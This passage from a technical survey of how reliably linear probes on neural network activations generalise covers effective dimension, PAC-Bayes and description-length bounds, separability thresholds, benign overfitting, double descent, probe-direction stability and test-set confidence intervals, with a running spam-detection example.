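where τ is a threshold that plays the same role as the penalty strength in training. A direction whose variance is far above τ counts as almost 1, and one far below τ as almost 0. If 50 directions have a variance of 10 and the other 4,046 have a variance of 0.01, then d(1) is about 86.

For linear regression with squared error, fitting noise contributes an error of roughly the noise variance times d(τ)/n. In the example, d(τ)/n is about 4%, compared with more than 200% for d/n. The rest of the error comes from shrinking the weights on low-variance directions. It is small only if those directions carry little information about the label, which can't be determined from the eigenvalues.

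The researcher can estimate the eigenvalues without labels, using as many emails as she can collect. More emails help because a covariance matrix computed from 2,000 emails has at most 1,999 nonzero eigenvalues, even if the population covariance matrix has more. An error estimate at n = 2,000 can then be well below the error rate of guessing, but it depends on an assumption about where spam lies in the spectrum.

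### The Spectral Identifiability Principle

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a test that uses the spectrum to predict whether a probe will be reliable. The test starts from the matrix Γ = E[h hᵀ], which Huang calls the Fisher operator. Its entries are the average products of every pair of coordinates of h. The k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span a subspace U, and the eigengap λₖ − λₖ₊₁ is the difference between the smallest of those k eigenvalues and the next one down. When Γ is estimated from n examples, the error Δ is the largest difference between the estimate and Γ along any direction.

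In the theorem, the angle Θ between U and the estimated subspace satisfies sin Θ ≤ Δ/gap. Tilting the subspace by this angle changes a probe's score by at most a multiple of B sin Θ, where B is the length of the longest representation. This can flip only predictions whose scores are already close to zero. By assumption, the best probe in U gives a score within t of zero with probability at most C·t^κ, so the estimated probe disagrees with it on a share of inputs at most proportional to (Δ/gap)^κ. Since Δ shrinks roughly like √(log d / n), the number of examples needed grows with log d / gap². Huang concludes that a probe is stable if Δ is smaller than the eigengap.

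The condition is too lenient. Suppose the true eigenvalues for two directions are 1 and 0, and the estimates are 0.45 and 0.55. Then Δ is 0.55, well below the gap of 1, yet the estimated leading direction is the wrong one, so sin Θ is 1. Because one eigenvalue can fall by Δ while the next rises by Δ, the correct inequality is sin Θ ≤ 2Δ/gap. The bound on disagreement requires Δ to be even smaller. No score can exceed B, so the assumption about scores near zero forces C·B^κ to be at least 1. With the constants in Huang's appendix, the bound therefore drops below 100% only when Δ is below 0.41 times the gap, or 0.21 times the gap after the correction.

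Huang tested the principle on 100 to 1,000 synthetic examples from mixtures of normal distributions and of heavier-tailed Student-t distributions. sin Θ always stayed below Δ/gap, so random samples did not produce the worst case above. Misclassification changed sharply around 500 examples, where Δ approached the gap. With heavy tails, limiting extreme values made the estimates more stable.

A more basic problem is that Γ is computed without labels. Huang says that it captures the geometry that separates the classes, but if the researcher replaced her spam labels with coin tosses, Γ, Δ and the eigengap would stay the same, and so would the test's result. The theorem compares the estimated probe with the best probe inside U. If spam shows up mainly in the fiftieth direction and k is 10, that best probe may be little better than guessing, and passing the test would only mean that the researcher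 can recover it. Since Γ is also computed without subtracting the mean, its first eigenvector may just reflect the average activation that all emails share.

The theorem also leaves out the error from learning the weights. Its probe takes only the subspace U from the sample, then uses the direction within U that is best for the whole population. The researcher has to learn that direction from 2,000 labels.

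Huang did not test the principle on a language model, but an appendix describes how to do so. A researcher would split her data in two, compute the matrix on each half, and estimate Δ as half the difference between the two matrices. She could estimate the gap too, but would still have to assume k, C and κ. The test would be hard to pass if the spectrum fell smoothly. For example, if the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, Δ at 2,000 examples is on the order of 0.07, but the gap after the tenth eigenvalue is only 0.009.

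### Overfitting in the low-variance directions

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, measured the effect of the spectrum in real networks, though these were image classifiers. They probed three networks trained on ImageNet, using 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They replaced a share of the training labels with wrong ones and kept the test labels correct. They varied the number of leading principal directions available to each probe from 2 to the full 512 or 1,280.

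With correct labels, using all directions was the best choice or practically as good as the best. With 40% wrong labels, the probe on EfficientNet-B0 reached 49.0% accuracy when it used all 1,280 directions and 85.0% when it used about 60. A probe on the same network reached 88.8% with correct labels. On ResNet-18, cutting the number of directions from 512 to 40 reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 21.7 to 4.1 points.

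Keeping only the first 40 directions lost little, because they held at least 98.5% of the measured separation between class averages in every network. The remaining directions mainly helped the probe fit wrong labels. To check whether the order of the directions mattered, Wang and Zhang projected the activations onto random subspaces of the same size. This gave roughly 40% to 75% of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from having fewer weights.

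They then held back 1,000 of the 5,000 images, with correct labels, to choose either the number of directions or the strength of the penalty. The table gives the test accuracy when 40% of the labels on the remaining 4,000 images are wrong.

| Network | All directions, default penalty | Chosen number of leading directions, default penalty | All directions, chosen penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
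| VGG-16 | 58.2% | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 50.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |

Choosing only the penalty also beat choosing both the penalty and the number of directions, in all six combinations of network and noise level. Most of the large improvement therefore arose because the default penalty was too weak for such noisy labels, so Wang and Zhang present their method as a diagnostic and don't recommend it for training probes.

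The result supports the idea behind effective dimension, since a probe with 1,280 inputs per class worked almost as well with 60, but it doesn't provide a bound. Wang and Zhang give an inequality for when dropping directions should help, but they call it an interpretive criterion and leave its constants unspecified. The effect was also weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With 20% wrong labels, the full set of directions was still best, and with 40%, dropping directions gained 1.7 points. CIFAR's classes are everyday objects and animals, much like those the networks had learned to tell apart, so we would expect them to dominate the leading directions. There is no comparable reason to expect spam, let alone deception, to account for a large share of the variance in a language model's activations.

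### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds charge a probe for how far training has moved it from a starting point. The researcher first chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over weight vectors, without looking at the training data. After training she chooses a second distribution, Q, centred on the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)],

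where both averages are over probes drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. If both are normal distributions with standard deviation s in every direction, it equals ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²), where w₀ is the centre of the prior.

Suppose the representations in the margin bound example are scaled so that R = 1 and γ = 0.1, w has length 1, the prior is centred at zero, and s = 0.05. The divergence is then 1/(2 × 0.05²) = 200. Drawing from Q instead of using w shifts each score by a random amount with a standard deviation of at most 0.05, so a training email at distance 0.1 lands on the wrong side in at most 2.3% of draws. The term that depends on the divergence is 0.228, so the bound is 0.023 + 0.228, or about 25%.

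This is the average error of the randomly drawn probes. The trained probe errs at most twice as often, because whenever it misclassifies an email, at least half of the draws do too. Its error bound is therefore 50%, no better than guessing. A sharper version of the inequality lowers the bounds to about 16% for the random probes and 32% for the trained one. With 2,000 emails, the guarantee is now better than guessing, but it still assumes a margin of a tenth of the activations' length.

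The researcher must choose the prior without using the data that the bound is applied to, and can then compute the divergence exactly. A good prior makes the bound much tighter. For example, the researcher could train a first probe on 1,000 emails, centre the prior on its weights, and apply the bound to the other 1,000. If further training on those other emails hardly moved the weights, the divergence would be close to zero.

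### Description length

We can also read the divergence as a number of bits. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both already have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is close to 0 bits when the probe confidently predicts the correct label, and about 10 bits when it gives that label a probability of 1 in 1,000. The total over all examples is the cross-entropy from the training objective, measured in bits.

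Bob doesn't have the probe, so the code length must include a description of it. In the variational code, Alice in effect sends the weights, which takes KL(Q‖P), and then the labels. The 200 nats from the PAC-Bayes example are about 289 bits, while the 32 bits per weight in the bound by Zhu and colleagues add up to 131,104 bits. The variational code is shorter because it transmits each weight only as precisely as the predictions require.

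The online or prequential code doesn't send the weights at all. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. She and Bob both train the same probe on this block, with the same random seed, and she uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(block i+1 | probe trained on blocks 1 to i).

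For the researcher's 2,000 emails the calculation might look like this, with invented costs per label.

| Emails | Training emails for the probe | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 250 | 0 | 1.00 | 250 |
| 251 to 500 | 250 | 0.80 | 200 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 500 | 0.60 | 300 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.45 | 450 |

The code length is 1,200 bits, compared with 2,000 without a probe. Fitting the training emails perfectly doesn't shorten the code, because each probe is used to encode only labels it wasn't trained on. If the labels were coin tosses, a code fixed in advance would save k bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Saving 800 bits is therefore overwhelming evidence that the labels are related to the representations. This guarantee holds at n = 2,000 and for any d, and requires only that the blocks and the training method are fixed beforehand. But it only rules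 out coin tosses, and doesn't bound the true error of the final probe.

In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also count bits to argue that their probes could not have learned difficult reasoning tasks without help from the language model. They show that if the labels are coin tosses and the probe's trained parameters can store P bits, its expected training accuracy on N examples is at most ½ + √(P ln 2 / (2N)). For this bound to stay below 60% with their 20,000 examples, P would have to be under 577 bits. However, for a true-or-false task on their main model, the final linear layer alone has 7,168 weights, or about 115,000 bits at 16 bits each. The bound is then 191%, which places no limit on accuracy. Their argument therefore requires the probe's effective capacity to be far below this count, and they do not measure that capacity.

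Their experimental check is more informative. Probes on a randomly initialised network scored between 51% and 54% on the true-or-false tasks, close to guessing. But on the two easier versions of a task with four possible answers, they reached 55% and 57%, where guessing would give 25%. On that task, at least, the trained parameters were enough to beat guessing without a pretrained network.

### What code lengths show in practice

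Voita and Titov tested their method on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes were small neural networks with two hidden layers, so the results don't directly concern linear probes. One task was to predict each word's part of speech. In a control version, each distinct word had the same random tag wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words.

On the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The online code gave the opposite order, with 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. Memorising thousands of arbitrary tags takes many examples, and every label sent before the probe has learned them adds bits to the code. Across 10 probe configurations on this layer, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order in 8, while code length put them in the right order in all 10.

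These experiments used about 950,000 labelled words. A smaller experiment used 6,851 examples of relations between nouns, which is closer to the sample sizes in many probing studies. The online code length was 8,800 bits on ELMo's first layer and 11,800 bits when random matrices replaced the weights above the word embeddings. Code length can thus distinguish a trained network from a random one using several thousand examples, though accuracy also did so here, at 75.2% for the trained network and 69.1% for the random one.

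Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use a closely related quantity, Bayesian evidence. It is the probability of all the labels given the representations, averaged over the prior:

p(y | h) = ∫ p(y | h, w) p(w) dw.

This probability is the product of the probabilities one would assign to the labels by predicting them one at a time and updating the distribution over w after each. The negative logarithm of the evidence is therefore the length of an online code with one example per block. Evidence is low for a probe family too simple to explain the labels, and also for one that could have explained almost any labels, because such a family spreads its probability over all of them.

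Immer and colleagues used the evidence to choose the penalty and the type of probe for each representation, and applied the method to 28 tasks. Random representations never outperformed pretrained ones. For linear probes that predict German parts of speech from BERT, weakening the penalty widened the gap between training and test performance and lowered the evidence. When they gave every weight its own penalty, the best linear probes for English effectively set many weights to zero, which fits the idea that a probe's real complexity can be well below d. The coding argument doesn't justify that last experiment, though, because the penalties were chosen using the data, so Alice would have to send them to Bob too.

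### The choice of prior and the measure of complexity

Code length and evidence both depend on the prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that researchers can always adjust the prior to favour the probe they prefer. The PAC-Bayes bound is still valid for any prior chosen in advance, and a poor choice only makes it looser. But when researchers compare code lengths between two representations, a prior that suits one better can change the ranking.

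Pimentel and colleagues propose keeping accuracy and complexity separate. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in the family is both simpler and more accurate, and plotting all such probes gives a curve for each representation. To get a single score, they compute the area under the curve, which requires an upper limit on complexity. They measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix, by its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), or by how well the probe can fit shuffled labels. For a two-class probe with one weight vector, the nuclear norm is ‖w‖, which the margin bound also depends on.

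Their results show why simplicity alone is a poor criterion. Among the simplest probes, the best representation for labelling parts of speech was a vector that encodes only the word's identity, which beat BERT. Most words usually take one part of speech, so a simple probe can do well by looking it up. On full dependency parsing, which requires the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, BERT and similar models did much better. The curves help compare representations, but they don't bound any probe's true error.

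### Usable information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define the information that a representation provides after n training examples. It is the reduction in the average number of bits needed to encode a new label, compared with a predictor that uses only label frequencies. This value can be negative. If a probe trained on 50 emails needs 1.3 bits per new label and the label-frequency predictor needs 1, the value is −0.3 bits. In their experiments, BERT's high-dimensional representations did worse than label frequencies when training examples were very scarce, which they attribute to overfitting under weak priors.

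With unlimited data, their measure converges to what Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call predictive V-information, where V is the set of allowed predictors, such as linear probes. The usable information is the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can achieve without the representation, minus the lowest they can achieve with it. It is the counterpart, in bits, of the best linear probe's accuracy. Unlike Shannon's mutual information, it can increase through computation. For example, decrypting a message adds no mutual information, but it makes the content available to a simple predictor.

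Xu and colleagues also bound the error of estimating this quantity from n examples. If every log-probability lies between −M and M, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate is within

4·(Rademacher complexity) + 2M√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

of the true value. They work this out for linear regression with bounded weights, where the result depends on the lengths of the inputs and outputs but not on the number of dimensions.

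The same theorem applies to a logistic probe with bounded scores. If R/γ is 10 and the probe gives the emails closest to the boundary a score of 1, scores can range from −10 to 10. The complexity is then at most 10/√n and M is about 10. The researcher can compute the estimate from her sample and enforce the limit on the scores in training. But at n = 2,000, with 95% confidence, the estimate could be off by about 3 bits. This guarantee is vacuous, because the usable information about a balanced yes-or-no label can't exceed 1 bit. For the theorem to guarantee an estimate within 0.05 bits, she would need about 7.4 million emails.

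## When the ratio of examples to dimensions decides the outcome

The bounds so far are upper limits on a probe's error, but its typical error can also be calculated, using an approach called proportional asymptotics. This approach assumes a particular model of the data, lets the sample size n and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio n/d, and computes the value that the probe's error converges to. That value applies to real activations only to the extent that the assumed model resembles them.

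In the usual model, representations follow a normal distribution, and an email with representation h is spam with probability

p(w* · h + b*),

where p is the logistic function that the probe also uses to turn scores into probabilities.

Researchers call the rule with weights w* the teacher, and the probe trained to recover it the student. The signal strength s is the standard deviation of the teacher's score w* · h. If s and b* are zero, the labels are coin tosses. When s is large, the representation almost determines them. The best linear probe in this model has the teacher's weights.

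### The separability threshold

Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution when the training set is linearly separable. If some weights w and bias b classify every training example correctly, doubling both repeatedly raises the probability of every correct label each time, so the cross-entropy approaches zero without reaching it. In practice, the software returns large weights that depend on when it stopped.

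Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when this happens. For coin-toss labels, Cover's count already puts the switch at two examples per dimension. For labels from a teacher with b* = 0, the probability that the training set is separable approaches 1 if d/n is above

κ(s) = min over t of E[(Z − tV)₊²],

and approaches 0 if d/n is below it. Z is a standard normal variable, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. V is a second standard normal variable X multiplied by its label, which is +1 with probability p(sX) and −1 otherwise.

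The formula comes from geometry. Each direction in activation space gives a list of n values, one per email, with the sign flipped for ordinary emails. The training set is separable if some weighted sum of these lists has only positive entries. In the model, only the teacher's direction is related to the labels, so the other d − 1 lists are noise and span a random subspace of n-dimensional space. Together with the teacher's list, they can separate the training set if this subspace meets the cone of lists that become non-negative when we add some multiple of the teacher's list. A random subspace typically meets a cone once the subspace's dimension exceeds the mean squared distance from a random normal vector to the cone. Dividing this mean squared distance by n gives κ(s). Without a signal, the best t is 0 and the expectation is 1/2, which is Cover's threshold.

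Evaluating the formula for three signal strengths gives the following thresholds.

| Signal strength s | Error of the best linear probe | Examples per dimension at the threshold | Emails at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 8,200 |
| 2.24 | 20.5% | 3.1 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 10.5% | 5.4 | 22,100 |

A stronger signal raises the threshold because the teacher's direction already classifies most emails correctly, so fewer mistakes are left to correct using the noise directions. The covariance of the representations doesn't matter as long as every direction has some variance, because stretching or rotating the space doesn't change whether a separating boundary exists. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from normal to elliptical distributions and to other models of yes-or-no labels.

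Unequal classes also make separation easier. If the labels are unrelated to the representations and 90% of them are 1, the theoretical threshold is d/n = 0.255, or 3.9 examples per dimension instead of 2. Candès and Sur checked this by simulating 50 datasets of 4,000 examples for each setting. None was separable when d/n was below 0.24, and all were when it was above 0.28. A perfect fit is therefore even weaker evidence when a probe looks for something rare.

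The researcher's 2,000 emails are far short of all these thresholds. For a teacher with s = 5, she would need more than 22,000 before she could expect a linear probe not to fit them perfectly.

*RAPTOR* counted 152 of 168 training sets as separable, with one set for each combination of 28 layers and six datasets. It trained a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, on each set once at each of three very weak penalty settings, and counted the set as separable if any of the three classifiers made no training errors. The sarcastic headlines were separable at all 28 layers, but a dataset of true and false factual statements was separable at only 22. A simpler algorithm, the perceptron, found a perfect fit in 144 cases. The support vector machine solver often warned that it had not converged, so the study treats the count as a diagnostic, not as proof. The warnings mainly cast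 doubt on the 16 failures, since a classifier with no training errors proves separability however it was found, so the true number may be above 152.

### Splitting the probe into signal and noise

*RAPTOR* uses the teacher–student model to explain how accurate a penalised logistic probe is and how much its direction varies. The model assumes that all directions have equal variance and that b* = 0. The trained weight vector splits into a part along w* and a part at right angles to it. On a new email, the probe's score is then

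αZ + σW,

where Z is the teacher's score divided by s, and W is independent noise. Both have a standard normal distribution. (This α is unrelated to the penalty strength in the training objective, and σ is now a number and not the logistic function.) As n and d grow, α and σ converge to the solution of three equations that depend only on n/d, s and the penalty strength. The theorem is an adaptation of one by Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi from 2019.

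Given Z, the correct label is 1 with probability p(sZ), and the probe predicts 1 with probability Φ(αZ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over Z gives the accuracy:

accuracy = E[p(sZ) Φ(αZ/σ) + (1 − p(sZ)) (1 − Φ(αZ/σ))].

For a given s, the probe's accuracy depends only on the ratio α/σ. It is at chance when the ratio is 0 and approaches the accuracy of the best linear probe as the ratio grows.

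The same two numbers describe the direction. The cosine of the angle between the probe and the teacher is α/√(α² + σ²). If two researchers train on independent samples, their noise parts are nearly at right angles in high dimensions, so the cosine between their probes is about

α² / (α² + σ²).

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, solved the equations without a penalty for s = √5 (about 2.24). Their solutions give these values when converted to α and σ.

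| | 5 examples per dimension | 10 examples per dimension | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 3.35 | 2.61 | 2.24 |
| σ | 2.12 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 73.5% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| Cosine with the teacher | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Cosine between two independent probes | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1 |

In 4,096 dimensions, the first column corresponds to about 20,500 emails and the second to about 41,000. Sur and Candès ran tens of thousands of simulations at the second column's ratio of examples to dimensions, using 2,000 to 8,000 examples. The average inflation of the weights was within 0.3% of their prediction. Their predictions also held for simulated genetic data, in which each coordinate takes only three values.

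In the table, α also exceeds the teacher's 2.24, which makes the probe overconfident. With 5 examples per dimension, the weights are on average 1.5 times too large. For an email that is spam with probability 90%, the probe's typical score corresponds to 96%. The overconfidence doesn't change the predicted label, but it matters to someone who uses the probability to decide which emails a person should review.

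The model predicts a much higher error rate for the researcher's own sample. With 2,000 examples in 4,096 equally variable dimensions, a heavily penalised probe would misclassify about 34% of new emails even if the teacher determined every label exactly, and the best possible training method would do only slightly better. Her probe misclassifies only 10%, so her activations must differ greatly from what the model assumes, most likely because spam shows up in directions in which they vary a lot. In that case n/d understates how much data she has, because d counts thousands of directions that hardly matter.

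### The check on real activations

*RAPTOR* tested whether the formula still describes trends in real activations. The tests covered 12 settings, using two language models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) with three datasets and two layers each. In each setting, probes were trained on six fractions of the training data, with five random seeds for each fraction, and their accuracy was measured on held-out examples.

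They could not observe the teacher's score, so they substituted the score of a separate classifier, computed only for examples it had not been trained on. They then fitted a line to predict the probe's score from this substitute, and used the line's slope and the scatter around it in place of α and σ in the accuracy formula. The median Spearman correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.86, and the 12 values ranged from 0.60 to 1. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a value of 1 means that the formula put the six sample sizes in the right order.

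This is modest support for the theory. For each setting, the study reports the highest correlation found across penalties, which inflates the figures. Even without that selection, a correlation of 0.60 over six points would arise by chance about one time in eight. Accuracy also tends to rise with sample size, so any predictor that does the same would correlate with accuracy. And the predictor uses quantities fitted to the trained probe, so researchers can't use it to estimate a probe's accuracy before training.

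*RAPTOR* concludes that accuracy depends largely on n/d and not on n itself. The experiment can't separate the two, because d was fixed within each setting. Separating them would require varying d as well and checking whether probes with the same n/d reach the same accuracy.

### Why fitting every label can be harmless

A probe that fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, can still predict well. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens for linear regression with squared error. They studied the case where many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and took the shortest of them.

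In the earlier spectrum, for example, 50 directions have variance 10 and the other 4,046 have variance 0.01. Suppose whether an email is spam depends only on the first 50, and one ordinary email is mislabelled as spam. The probe can move this email's score from −1 to +1 by adding to its weights a small multiple of the email's own pattern in the other 4,046 directions. A new email has an unrelated pattern there, almost at right angles to the first, so memorising the wrong label typically changes the new email's score by only about 0.03.

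Each further correction adds to the disturbance. Bartlett and colleagues show that, up to constant factors, the noise in the labels adds

noise variance × (k/n + n/R), with R = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

to the expected squared error, where both sums run over the eigenvalues after the first k. The first k directions are the ones the probe estimates in the ordinary way, at a cost of k/n. R measures how many directions are left to absorb the noise. The number k is the smallest for which the variance in the remaining directions, divided by the largest of their eigenvalues, is at least a constant times n. If k is not small compared with n, the fit isn't benign. The total variance, divided by the largest eigenvalue, must also be small compared with n, or the probe loses too much of the signal.

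For the researcher, k = 50 gives 50/2,000 + 2,000/4,046, or about 0.52. If 100,000 low-variance directions shared the same total variance, the sum would be only 0.045. R can't exceed the number of dimensions, so with 2,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions the second term is at least 0.49 whatever the spectrum. Benign overfitting in the strict sense, where the error comes close to the best possible, requires many more dimensions than examples, and a ratio of two is not enough. A classifier can still do well because it only needs to get the sign of the score right.

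Bartlett and colleagues also give examples of spectra that qualify. In an infinite-dimensional space with a fixed covariance, the eigenvalues must decay at almost exactly the rate 1/j. In a finite-dimensional space, they can decay very fast if a small, equal amount of variance is added in every direction. The dimension must then be much larger than n, and the total added variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

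The theorem assumes that the average label is a linear function of the representation. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that in regression, without this condition, the shortest exact fit generally doesn't approach the best linear predictor, even when the spectrum is ideal. Labels of 0 and 1 rarely meet the condition, since their average is a probability and a linear function can go below 0 or above 1.

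### Double descent and the ridge penalty

A perfect fit does the most damage when the probe can only just achieve it. This is easiest to see for squared error when all directions have equal variance, a case that Belkin, Hsu and Xu analysed at about the same time. Let S be the variance of the signal and N that of the noise. The shortest exact fit then exceeds the best linear predictor's expected squared error by

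- S(1 − n/d) + N · n/(d − n − 1) when n is below d − 1,
- N · d/(n − d − 1) when n is above d + 1, where an exact fit is no longer possible and ordinary least squares takes its place.

Adding a ridge penalty, which penalises squared weights in the training objective, changes these results. The table compares both methods for d = 4,096 and S = N = 1. A predictor that always outputs 0 would have an excess error of 1.

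| Emails | Excess error without a penalty | Excess error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.47 | 0.79 |
| 4,000 | 42.1 | 0.62 |
| 4,200 | 39.8 | 0.61 |
| 8,192 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 40,960 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Without a penalty, doubling the data from 2,000 to 4,000 emails makes the error almost 30 times larger. With 2,000 emails, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the shortest has fairly small weights. With 4,000, few do, and even the shortest needs very large weights to reproduce the noise. Well above 4,096 emails, the probe can no longer fit the noise and averages over it. This is called double descent because the error, usually plotted against the number of weights, falls, climbs to a peak where an exact fit first becomes possible, and falls again.

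The best penalty removes the peak, so that more data always help. It makes little difference once there are ten emails per dimension.

For a logistic probe, the problem occurs at the separability threshold instead of at n = d. Sur and Candès found that α and σ grow without limit as n/d approaches the threshold. This affects the predicted probabilities more than the error rate. The error rate depends only on α/σ and can't be much worse than guessing, so it need not peak as sharply.

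With a ridge penalty, logistic regression has a finite solution even on separable data. Shrinking all the weights equally would not change any predicted labels, so the penalty improves accuracy only if it reduces σ by a larger factor than α. On separable data, a very weak penalty brings the probe close to the boundary with the widest margin. If the penalty is very strong and the classes are balanced, the weights point along the difference between the average spam email and the average ordinary email. The best penalty strength is often between these extremes and depends on the signal and the noise.

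In its main experiments, *RAPTOR* tries 100 penalty strengths on a validation set, keeps the most accurate, and retrains on the training and validation data together. It tests six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, randomly split into training, validation and test data. Average accuracy at the best layer was 86.6% with a tuned penalty and 83.6% with a fixed one. The difference was largest on noisy or subjective tasks. On a hate-speech dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, tuning raised accuracy from 69.8% to 77.0%. On simple statements about cities, the fixed penalty already reached 99.8%, and tuning did not improve it.

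### A stable accuracy does not imply a stable direction

Some researchers use a probe's weight vector for steering as well as classification, adding it to a network's activations to change the text the network generates. They then need to know whether training the probe on another sample would have given roughly the same vector.

Accuracy doesn't show whether two probes have learned the same direction. In the model with 5 examples per dimension, two independently trained probes are both 73.5% accurate, but the cosine between them is 0.71 and they disagree on about a quarter of new emails. Probes can also agree on nearly all emails while having very different directions. Suppose a representation has two normally distributed coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, yet they classify 99.4% of inputs identically, because the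 second coordinate is almost always too small to change the prediction. Multiplying that coordinate by 100 and dividing its weights by 100 would leave every prediction unchanged but bring the cosine close to 1, so a cosine between probes is meaningful only for a given scaling of the coordinates.

*RAPTOR* measures stability by dropping a random 20% of the training and validation data, retraining, repeating this 20 times, and taking the average absolute cosine between the resulting directions. The table compares its method with three others, including xRFM, which is nonlinear but also yields a direction. Accuracies are averages over all layers and all 36 combinations of model and dataset, and stability is the median over the 18 combinations tested.

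| Method | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 74.7% | 0.99 |
| Logistic probe, fixed penalty | 78.3% | 0.81 |
| *RAPTOR*, chosen penalty | 81.9% | 0.90 |
| xRFM | 81.9% | 0.70 |

The least accurate method has the most stable direction, and two methods with the same accuracy differ widely in stability. Part of the gap between those two may come from scale, since the study measured xRFM's directions in standardised coordinates and the others in the original ones. Any two runs also shared about 80% of their examples, so the stability scores give little evidence about fresh data and don't test the formula α²/(α² + σ²), which assumes independent samples.

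*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which are the weight vectors of linear probes that separate activations for a concept, such as striped textures, from activations for random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of such a vector, summed over its coordinates, falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. In experiments with 10 to 300 random examples, they found roughly this rate for images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, including activations from a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

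Quantities computed from the vector may not stabilise at the same rate as the vector itself. TCAV, the method these vectors were invented for, measures the share of a class's examples for which moving along the vector would raise the network's score for that class. The variance of this share often stopped falling as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to borderline examples, where the effect is so close to zero that tiny changes in the vector reverse its sign. They recommend averaging the share over several runs, which divides its variance by the number of runs.

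The 1/N law also leaves out the variance that comes from the choice of concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau hold the dimension and the concept examples fixed, so the vector converges to a limit that depends on which concept examples the researcher collected. For the difference between class averages, the full variance is T₁/n₁ + T₀/N, where n₁ and N are the numbers of concept and random examples, and T₁ and T₀ are the total variances of the two classes. With 50 concept examples, 300 random ones and equal total variances, the random examples contribute only 14% of the full variance. Only more concept examples can reduce the other 86%, however many random ones are added.

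## What a held-out test set guarantees

The bounds and formulas so far are ways to infer a probe's true error from its training examples. The researcher can also measure this error on the 1,000 emails she kept out of training. The precision of this measurement does not depend on the number of dimensions.

### The interval for a single probe

Her probe is already fixed when she opens the test set, so each test email is an independent trial in which the probe makes a mistake with probability R, its true error. Let N be the number of test emails, let Xᵢ be 1 if the probe gets email i wrong and 0 otherwise, and let T be the test error, the average of the Xᵢ.

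For any λ > 0, T exceeds R by at least ε exactly when e^(λΣ(Xᵢ − R)) is at least e^(λNε). The probability that a positive quantity reaches a threshold is at most its mean divided by that threshold. Since the emails are independent, the mean here is a product of N factors, and a lemma by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits each factor to e^(λ²/8). Hence

P(T − R ≥ ε) ≤ e^(Nλ²/8 − λNε).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2Nε²). The same limit holds in the other direction, so the probability of a deviation of ε either way is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

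ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043, so the interval for her probe's accuracy runs from 85.7% to 94.3%. A margin of ±0.05 would require 738 test emails. The bound based on Cover's count required about 33 million training emails for the same margin.

The same inequality does not apply to the 2,000 training emails, because the probe was fitted to them. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that misleading samples are rare for any one classifier, but training may pick a classifier for which this sample is misleading.

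Hoeffding's interval is wider than necessary here because it has to hold for every true error, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. The number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of k mistakes or fewer is

Σ C(N, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to k.

This probability falls as R rises, so the upper limit for the true error is the value of R at which the probability equals δ. Any larger R would make such a good result less likely than δ. For 100 mistakes in 1,000, the limit is 11.7%. A two-sided interval uses δ/2 at each end and puts the accuracy between 88.0% and 91.8%.

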